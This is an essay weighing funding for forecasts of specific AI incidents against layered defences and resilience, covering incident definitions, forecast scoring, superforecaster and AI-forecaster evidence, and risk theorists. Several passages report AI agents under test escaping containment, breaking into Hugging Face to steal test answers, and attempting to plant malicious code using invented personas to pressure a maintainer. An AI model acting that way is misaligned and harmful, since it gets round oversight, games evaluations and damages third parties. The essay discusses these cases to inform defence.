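# Funding forecasts of specific AI incidents or layered defences against them

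## What is being compared: predicting an incident and building layers against it

Governments, foundations and AI companies spend money to reduce the harm that AI systems may cause. Some of it pays people to estimate how likely a specific event is, such as someone using an AI model to shut down a power grid before the end of 2028. Some of it pays for protections that are in place whether or not anyone predicted the event, such as filters on the models, backups of important data and spare hospital beds. A funder with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

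People who work on AI risk hold three views on what to fund. Some would fund forecasts of specific incidents, because defenders who know which attack is likely, and roughly when, can put scarce protection where it will matter. Others would fund layers of protection and the ability to recover, because the worst incidents may well be ones nobody predicted. A third group would fund a forecast only if someone has agreed in advance which protective action a given result will trigger.

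### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses as well as actual harm.

The broadest widely used definition comes from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive of public reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in a similar way without the AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, the database includes an event in which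 a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually excludes one in which the robot's own safety mechanism shuts it down.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could have led to one of these outcomes but did not is an "AI hazard".

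*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, uses a narrower term, "serious incident", for one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU must report such incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days for deaths and two days for infrastructure disruptions, according to the Commission's text of *Article 73*. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank.

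California's law SB 53 covers only developers of the largest models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
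- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the choice matters. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering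 with the company's public models.

The AI Incident Database lists the breach as incident 1604, dated 11 July, with 12 press and company reports attached at one count. The OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents in the news has at least three entries for the same breach. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats it as harm that the malfunction directly caused. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the escape to 22 July, six days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

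In California, the breach was not a critical safety incident. An official of the state's emergency office told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, and the remaining one depends on whether the agents "deceived" OpenAI and whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's duties probably don't cover the breach either. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to the Act's exemption for testing before a product reaches the market, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible.

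Suppose that in June 2026 a funder had paid for a forecast of the probability that an AI system under test would cause an "AI incident" at another company by 20 July. The question would resolve as yes under the AI Incident Database's definition and no under California's. Under the OECD's, the answer would depend on which entry the judge consulted. A forecast of the number of such incidents would have the same problem, since the same breach could count as one, three or none. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among the field's unsolved questions when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

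### Four things that go by the name of forecasting

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Specific-event forecast | What is the probability that an AI agent will, by 31 December 2027, break into a hospital's network and force it to turn patients away? |
| Rate forecast | How many AI-assisted break-ins will the AI Incident Database add in 2027? |
| Conditional forecast | If anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best, what is the probability of that hospital attack within a year? |
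| Capability forecast | When will a downloadable model first complete a stated simulated network attack without human help? |

A rate forecast can help an insurer set prices or a regulator decide how many investigators to hire, but it doesn't show which hospital to protect. A capability forecast predicts what a system can do. An incident also requires a person (or an agent) with a reason to cause it, access to the model and a poorly defended target, so a forecaster who is right about the capability can still be badly wrong about the harm.

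Conditional forecasts look like the most useful kind for a funder, because comparing the probability of the hospital attack with and without a given safeguard can show how much the safeguard reduces the risk. For this to work, the question has to specify that someone imposes the safeguard while everything else stays the same. Otherwise, a forecaster could honestly give a higher probability of attack with the safeguard than without it, because companies may adopt it in response to worsening attacks.

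Much of what people call forecasting fits none of the rows in the table. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Hugging Face wrote that the July attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that "the industry has been forecasting". Such a scenario may be very useful to a security team, but nobody can score it without a date and a probability.

Scoring a forecast requires resolution rules, written before the event, that specify who decides the outcome, from which sources, by what date, and what happens in doubtful cases. It also helps to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted 279 new entries in the AI Incident Database between the start of 2025 and her report that October, or around 30 a month, which is a sensible first guess for the number of new entries the following month. But Hoffmann warns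 that the database depends on journalists and so over-represents whatever grabs attention, and that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely show up as single events. An event that has never happened has no direct base rate, so the forecaster has to borrow one from something similar and argue about how similar it is.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things to which they give 20% happen about one time in five, the things to which they give 70% about seven times in ten, and so on. Calibration alone is a low bar, because someone who repeats the base rate for every question will be calibrated and tell a funder nothing new. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

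The event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
The event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The Brier score is much less helpful for rare disasters. If a kind of event happens once in every hundred opportunities, a forecaster who always answers 1% will average 0.0099, while one who always answers 0%, and so tells the funder that the event is impossible, will average 0.0100. It would take an enormous number of questions to detect that difference. Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. Even if 1% is exactly right for each of a hundred independent questions, there is a 37% chance that none of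 the events happens. So funders who want forecasts of catastrophes mostly have to judge forecasters on their record with more common events and hope that the skill carries over.

### One attack, layer by layer

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes defence in depth as using multiple redundant layers of safety or security measures, each of which reduces the chance of catastrophe. These layers can be illustrated with an imaginary case in which a criminal wants an AI model's help to break into a hospital's computers, scramble its patient records and demand a ransom.

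The first layer is the model's safeguards. Its developer has trained it to refuse such requests, and separate programs screen its inputs and outputs. If the criminal disguises the request as a security exercise and gets some help anyway, the next layer is account monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers run slower, more thorough checks on conversations that the first filters flagged, and periodically search their logs for patterns that the instant checks missed. The provider closes the account, so the criminal downloads a model that runs on a private computer and needs no account.

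The remaining protection is outside the AI industry. The hospital may have fixed the software flaw that the attack needs, or may require a second proof of identity at login. (Against a biological attack, the equivalent barriers are physical, because the criminal needs materials, equipment and a place to work.) If the attacker gets in, someone has to notice, and automated alarms will not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Staff then respond by disconnecting the affected machines, and recover by restoring the records from a backup while neighbouring hospitals take the ambulances. The full harm occurs only if every layer fails, and the likelihood of that depends heavily on whether one cause can defeat several layers together.

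Something similar happened in July 2026, with an AI agent in the criminal's place. The UK's AI Security Institute was running hacking tests with the developers' filters switched off and internet access on, so the early layers were deliberately missing. According to the AISI *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Meanwhile, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm.

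AISI admits that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, so its layers of defence held against something it had not forecast. But by its own account, they held only narrowly in several instances, and relied more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

The case also illustrates why incident counts mostly leave out the successes of built-in safeguards. The attempt should qualify as a near harm under Atherton and McGregor's rule, because the maintainer's refusal came from outside the system. Had the developers' filters been on and stopped the agent at the start, there would probably have been nothing to record. A base rate drawn from these counts therefore reflects conditions in which the safeguards are already working, and it may be a poor guide to what happens if someone removes them.

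### Layers for one threat and layers for many

Some layers guard against only one route to harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check who each customer is and compare the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. This screening may stop a would-be bioterrorist, but it doesn't help the hospital with the scrambled records.

Other layers help against many different causes of harm. A backup restores those records whether a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a burst pipe destroyed them. Fast patching closes a software flaw to every attacker, and spare hospital capacity helps in an epidemic whether the pathogen came from a laboratory or an animal. Even these layers have limits, because a backup cannot make stolen records private again and extra beds do not prevent infections.

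A defence is general only relative to some set of threats. Hoffmann sorted incidents by how the harm came about and found six mechanisms, including deliberate misuse and what she calls integration harm, an unintended consequence of deploying a system in a particular setting. She argues that security measures may reduce misuse and attacks on AI systems but do nothing about integration harm.

Anyone who funds DNA screening has already made a loose forecast that mail-order DNA is a likely enough route to a weapon to be worth guarding. That forecast didn't need a date or a probability. The three camps disagree largely about whether adding a date and a probability would change what anyone builds.

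## The case for funding forecasts of specific incidents

Supporters of forecasting claim that better probabilities would improve decisions about what to protect, at a small cost compared with what governments and foundations already spend on AI policy. They don't say anyone can predict the date of the next AI disaster. *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*, by the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), makes this case in reply to a post by a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold. The case has five arguments, some of which support forecasting in general much more strongly than they support forecasts of single incidents.

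### 1. Choosing layers already involves probabilities

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers observe in *False Dichotomy Alert* that serious contingency planning quickly becomes very expensive. Planners therefore cannot guard against every threat and have to set priorities. Like the funder of DNA screening, they do this partly on unstated guesses about how likely each threat is.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two equally priced layers of defence. The first would prevent half the damage from an attack that would otherwise cause $200 million in losses, and the second would prevent half the damage from one that would otherwise cause $20 billion. The second is the better choice if the larger attack is more than a hundredth as likely as the smaller one. A funder who chooses the first is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the larger attack is less likely than that.

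Stating the probability as a number lets other people challenge it. Before the US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair" chance of success. *Value of Precision* (Friedman et al., 2017) cites an account in which a General Gray was still troubled 16 years later that he had not insisted on figures. He thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the key misunderstandings of the project.

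*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives a more serious example. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies called it highly probable that the country had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers treated this as certain. Only three of 18 Middle Eastern countries had such weapons, a base rate of about 17%, and there is no record that the analysts considered any such figure. Considering the base rate would have prompted someone to ask what evidence justified going from 17% to near certainty, though it couldn't have shown that Iraq had no weapons.

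This argument seems right, but most of it doesn't require forecasts of single incidents. DNA screening lasts for years once it is in place, and its value depends on how many attacks of that kind people attempt over that time, so the funder needs a forecast of the rate of attacks. Extra accuracy is also worth paying for only if it could change what the funder buys. In the example above, a funder who thinks the larger attack is a fifth as likely as the smaller one will buy the second layer, and would still buy it after learning that the true figure was an eighth.

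Knowing when an incident is likely matters more when a protection is too expensive to keep up all the time. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 after raising their estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. In an AI equivalent, a hospital network might pay for extra security staff only in the months when an attack looks unusually likely.

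### 2. Forecasting skill exists, and training improves it

The best evidence comes from four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events that mattered to national security. They faced 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

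The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments inside the tournament. As Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or no training, and to work alone or in teams. After the first year they put 60 of the most accurate people into elite teams and called them superforecasters. If these people had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average in the second year. Instead, they beat every other group by a wide margin. (Some of that lead may have come from working with other strong forecasters, but a funder can pay for that too.)

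The tournament's version of the Brier score added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its numbers are twice as large as on the scale used earlier, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are the average second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
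| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone answering 50% every time. Superforecasters were as accurate in the first week as the untrained group was in the last. Since questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, this head start could give defenders a couple of months' extra warning, enough to patch software but not to build a hospital wing.

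Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training also improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Tetlock and colleagues reported that, across more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

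The comparison with the analysts is the least reliable. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little that they beat experts. It concluded that nobody had shown superforecasters to be better than analysts with classified information. The project combined its forecasts with statistical algorithms, while the analysts traded in a market, so part of the gap may come from how each group pooled its opinions. This is a reason for funders to pay for good pooling and scoring, and to include security specialists rather than replace them.

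A more serious limit is that the organisers picked events that experts had judged in advance to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues say there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less and less as events get rarer, and that nobody has tested the methods on extreme risks. Chris Adams, a RAND researcher who did well in an internal forecasting tournament, says in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that questions about extremely unlikely events "often yield little practical value". Adams would rather predict quantities, such as the number of registered drones.

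Still, the tournament questions were mostly about single events with dates attached, so this argument does support forecasts of specific incidents that are reasonably likely and less than about a year away. These may well include another break-in by an AI agent under test, but probably not an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national power grid.

It is unclear how well forecasting skill carries over to AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from an earlier tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

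### 3. A precise question makes a vague fear testable

In *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026), the blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts a poor question, "Will 2027 be especially hot?", with a good one, which asks whether a named NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

Turning "AI will cripple our hospitals" into a question of the second kind takes more work, because someone has to decide how many patients a hospital must turn away, for how long, and who will judge whether this would have happened without an AI system. Two people who share the fear may discover that one is imagining a ransom demand at a single clinic and the other a national emergency. They would want different layers of defence, and finding this out before buying any is much cheaper.

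Scored questions can also show whose judgment to trust. FRI's chief executive wants to compare the forecasts of people in AI safety with those of more typical experts, because the two groups expect very different futures and governments will have to decide which group to believe.

Friedman and colleagues describe critics who object that explicit probabilities give "illusions of rigor" to subjective judgments. Other critics doubt that a one-off event has a probability at all. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that its uniqueness depends on which other events you compare it with. They also argue that forecasts improve when people can choose among more grades of probability, which suggests that the extra detail carries some information.

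Forecasts of unlikely events are already difficult to score, but the harder problem is that they do little to settle disagreements. Suppose one expert gives an incident a 20% chance of happening within a year and another gives it 2%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first expert by ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to one, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Ten such questions, if independent and all resolved without an incident, would favour the second expert by about 7.6 to one. A funder who wants to know whom to believe should therefore pay for batches of questions rather than single ones.

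Precision does favour specific-event forecasts over undated scenarios, but a rate forecast is just as testable, and usually more quickly. There is also a temptation to ask whatever is easiest to settle. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* warns that forecasting can become a "parlor game" unless the questions come from people with decisions to make. (Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters.)

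### 4. Conditional forecasts can rank safeguards before anyone buys them

FRI's chief executive says that decision-makers often find conditional forecasts about safeguards the most helpful, and that prediction markets have no good way to produce them.

Suppose forecasters put the chance of the hospital attack within a year at 10% if nothing changes, 8% if AI companies monitor accounts more closely, and 5% if someone pays hospitals to fix software flaws faster. If the two safeguards cost the same, the forecasts favour paying for faster fixes. That would still be good advice if the true chance of an attack were only 1%, a tenth of the forecast, as long as the safeguards reduced it in the same proportions.

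Faster software fixes at hospitals and DNA screening protect against different threats, so to compare them, a funder needs to know how likely a cyberattack is relative to a biological attack. An error about the likelihood of either can reverse the ranking.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. At most one of the three futures in the example will happen, so at least two of the forecasts will never be scored. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that about a year ago FRI tested AI forecasters on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. FRI is now testing them on cause and effect with Freeciv, a version of the strategy game Civilization in which researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and see what difference it makes.

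A funder can test a conditional forecast with a randomised trial if the forecast is about a rate. For example, it could pay for faster security fixes at 200 hospitals chosen at random, leave another 200 alone, and compare the number of break-ins in each group after a year with what the forecasters predicted. No such trial is possible for a single national catastrophe. Conditional forecasts are therefore a good reason to fund forecasting, but the ones a funder can verify are mostly about rates.

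### 5. AI systems are making forecasts cheap

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the human forecaster who writes Telling the Future, and who works with one of the companies building these systems, says that a model can do a person's week of research in half an hour. FRI's chief executive thinks that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

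AI systems are already about as accurate as the best humans on ordinary short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms ("market questions") and half from regularly updated data such as share prices ("dataset questions"). In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, with one from the company Cassi AI ranked highest. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

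Good Judgment disputes what this proves. The human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and keep revising. Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices, since one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but FRI acknowledges that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time. In July, FRI was planning a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

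*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the copying problem using 423,396 forecasts on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the market price they were shown. On ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Both seem to have added information beyond the price, though neither lead over it remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of entries tested.

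A more worrying result in the same analysis is that ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the best systems, scored 68.1 with the market price and only 51.5 without it. Few specific AI incidents have an active market, so a forecaster will often have no price to use. The specialised systems may do much better without one, but a funder should test that before relying on them.

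Good Judgment also pointed out that professional forecasters had been beating AI by a wide margin in tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but that margin has since nearly disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026, when Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, puts the gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual humans still took the top four places. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to humans and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

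Human and AI forecasters are both still weak at predicting AI itself. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best of both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous maths problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Some experts see these underestimates as one big correlated mistake that may not recur. Others suspect that starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, which works well elsewhere, fails in a field that changes this fast.

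Cheap AI forecasts make it practical to ask hundreds of narrow questions about single incidents, which would have been far too expensive with human teams. They also weaken the case for large grants to produce forecasts, since security teams will soon be able to buy their own. Funders are still needed for the work that AI hasn't made cheap, such as finding out which questions defenders would act on and checking how good AI forecasts of AI incidents are.

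## The case for funding layers and resilience instead of prediction

Accurate forecasts do little for safety if the damage comes from something nobody asked forecasters about. A critic of funding forecasts can make this argument while accepting that some people, and now some AI systems, forecast well. An online post in 2026 called for an end to forecasting grants, but the broader argument is decades old and comes from people who studied nuclear plants, chemicals and financial markets.

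The case for layers begins with the risk that funders will ask about the wrong events. Suppose a funder pays for forecasts of 20 serious AI incidents, each with a 2% chance of happening within a year. On average, 0.4 of them will happen. If the world has two serious AI incidents a year, the funder's list will miss an average of four out of five. Broader questions would cover more incidents, but a forecast of "an AI-assisted attack on a hospital somewhere" gives a defender much less to act on. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* makes the related point that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind past shocks, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those shocks took.

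Preparing for a named event may also narrow attention, since staff who spend a month rehearsing for one attack can't spend that month on anything else. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI policy, where much of the strategic thinking has gone into human extinction and AI-created abundance, and less into futures with frequent, costly accidents. But this observation is about what people write and doesn't measure how forecasts affect defenders.

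Relying on prediction also risks false confidence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests partly rewarded it for predicting what doctors already knew. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". However, the sepsis case supports better testing as much as it supports less prediction. Forecasting tournaments avoid this particular mistake because they ask about events that haven't happened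 yet.

The critics argue that general protections help against many different events. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend countering AI-written phishing emails with email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training, all of which also work against phishing emails written by humans. General protections can also catch unexpected events, as the AI Security Institute's ordinary monitoring did in July 2026.

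### Wildavsky's two strategies

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means preventing harms, and resilience means coping with them after they happen, learning from them and recovering.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will prevent it without making things worse. Resilience, they write, requires much less foresight but needs a large stock of versatile resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and capable organisations.

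Wildavsky did sometimes prefer anticipation. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, gives the conditions:

| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Change is predictable | Anticipate | More resilience, less anticipation |
| Change is unpredictable | More resilience, less anticipation | Rely on resilience |

A criminal attack that uses AI to exploit a software flaw with a known fix belongs in the top left, so by this rule the hospital should install the fix. An AI agent's escape from a test by a method nobody has seen before belongs in the bottom row. Wildavsky leaned towards resilience even when only one condition was missing, because a mistaken precaution can do harm and uses money that could have protected people in other ways. He also argued that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts face some risk. For example,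 a hospital that has never had an outage may have no practice at recovering from one.

By this definition, much of what AI funders call a layer is anticipation. Refusal training, account monitoring and DNA screening all try to stop a harm that someone has already imagined, while backups, spare hospital beds and incident response are resilience. Wildavsky also questioned whether adding more safety measures makes people safer. So his work supports funding recovery much more clearly than funding more preventive layers.

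Short thought the preference for resilience rested on questionable and possibly dangerous assumptions. If governments had followed Wildavsky's advice, they might not have built the extensive public-health monitoring that helped to reduce deaths. Short also objected that the people harmed by an error may not be the ones who benefit from the lesson. For example, a patient who dies because a hospital's computers are down does not benefit from the improved procedures that follow.

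### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a reason why forecasters will miss some accidents even in well-run systems. He argued that two features together lead to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators can foresee. The other is tight coupling, where there is so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone understands it.

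Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. A forecaster could easily have imagined a stuck valve or a misleading light, but small faults can combine in far too many ways to forecast each one.

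Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" for the same reason. Companies are adding fast and sometimes unpredictable AI agents to systems that were already complex and are more interconnected than when Perrow studied them. If a purchasing agent orders thousands of parts instead of one, a limit on orders per hour will contain the damage whether the cause was a bug, a misunderstanding or a hacker. Jackson also recommends narrow permissions, switches that stop a misbehaving agent, and ways to run power and water systems without AI.

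*Normal Accidents* is a good argument against trying to list every accident in advance, but it doesn't rule out forecasts of rates. An insurer may be able to estimate how many costly agent errors its customers will have next year without knowing how any of them will happen. Trying to list accidents may also be useful in itself. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* discusses rare combinations of events that cause accidents in thoroughly analysed systems, and looks for the value of probabilistic risk assessment in doing it repeatedly rather than in the numbers it produces.

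Perrow's theory also does not imply that more layers are always better, since each safety device adds complexity and can cause new accidents. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter dated four days after the accident began, argued that nuclear power should continue because people learn to make a technology safe by making mistakes with it. Both men doubted prediction, but they reached opposite conclusions about the same plant. Lodge (2009) advises public managers to examine the preconditions and side effects of each strategy, which seems wiser than assuming that anyone who gives up on prediction must choose resilience.

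### Taleb on the size of the loss

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan* (2007), argues that forecasters tend to estimate whether an event will happen, even though the damage depends on how large it is. This mistake matters most when losses have a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total harm.

Suppose that AI incidents costing at least $1 billion follow a power law, a common model of fat tails. The probability that such an incident costs more than *x* billion dollars is 1/*x*ᵃ, where a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. The average cost is *a*/(*a* − 1) billion dollars if *a* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. In the last column, the damage from any one incident is limited to $5 billion, perhaps by separating hospital networks so that an attack on one can't spread to the rest.

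| Exponent *a* | Average cost | Average cost with a $5 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | $2.5 billion |

Someone who knows that a billion-dollar incident is coming could still be wrong about its average cost by a factor of seven. Ten past incidents wouldn't help much, because with a true exponent of 1.5 the standard error would be about 0.5. The data would fit an exponent of 2 (an average of $2 billion) or 1 (an infinite average) reasonably well. With the limit in place, the average is between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion for every exponent in the table.

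This is why Taleb cares more about exposure, meaning how much someone stands to lose, than about the probability of the event. The argument is strong if the limit holds and losses from AI incidents have a fat tail. A fat tail is plausible, but there have been too few large incidents to check. Probabilities still matter to a funder who can't reduce every exposure, which is roughly Tetlock's reply to Taleb.

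### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Car insurers can point to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can use a physical model to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has observed. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events and no reliable model, so forecasters have only their own judgment.

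Those judgments vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show who is right either. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million disaster as 10,000 times more likely than it is. Each would need to answer about a trillion questions for us to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

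That figure is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that unlikely, roughly a thousand would be enough. A funder could conceivably collect a thousand questions about unlikely AI incidents, now that AI systems can answer them cheaply, but nobody can do this for extinction.

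Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for extinction risk but much weaker for the incidents that a hospital or a power company worries about. Criminals were holding hospital records to ransom long before they had AI, so forecasters have a base rate to start from. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and object only to using them in public policy. *AI as Normal Technology* goes too far in making the broader claim that there is no useful set of past events for AI risk in general.

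They want governments to choose policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong, rather than calculate expected costs and benefits. Their "no regret" measures include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI. They would also cautiously promote open models, which anyone can download. This would spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but they admit it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

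They also predict that limiting access to powerful AI would usually make the risks worse in the long run. It's hard to see how they could be confident of this if they think nobody can estimate AI risks.

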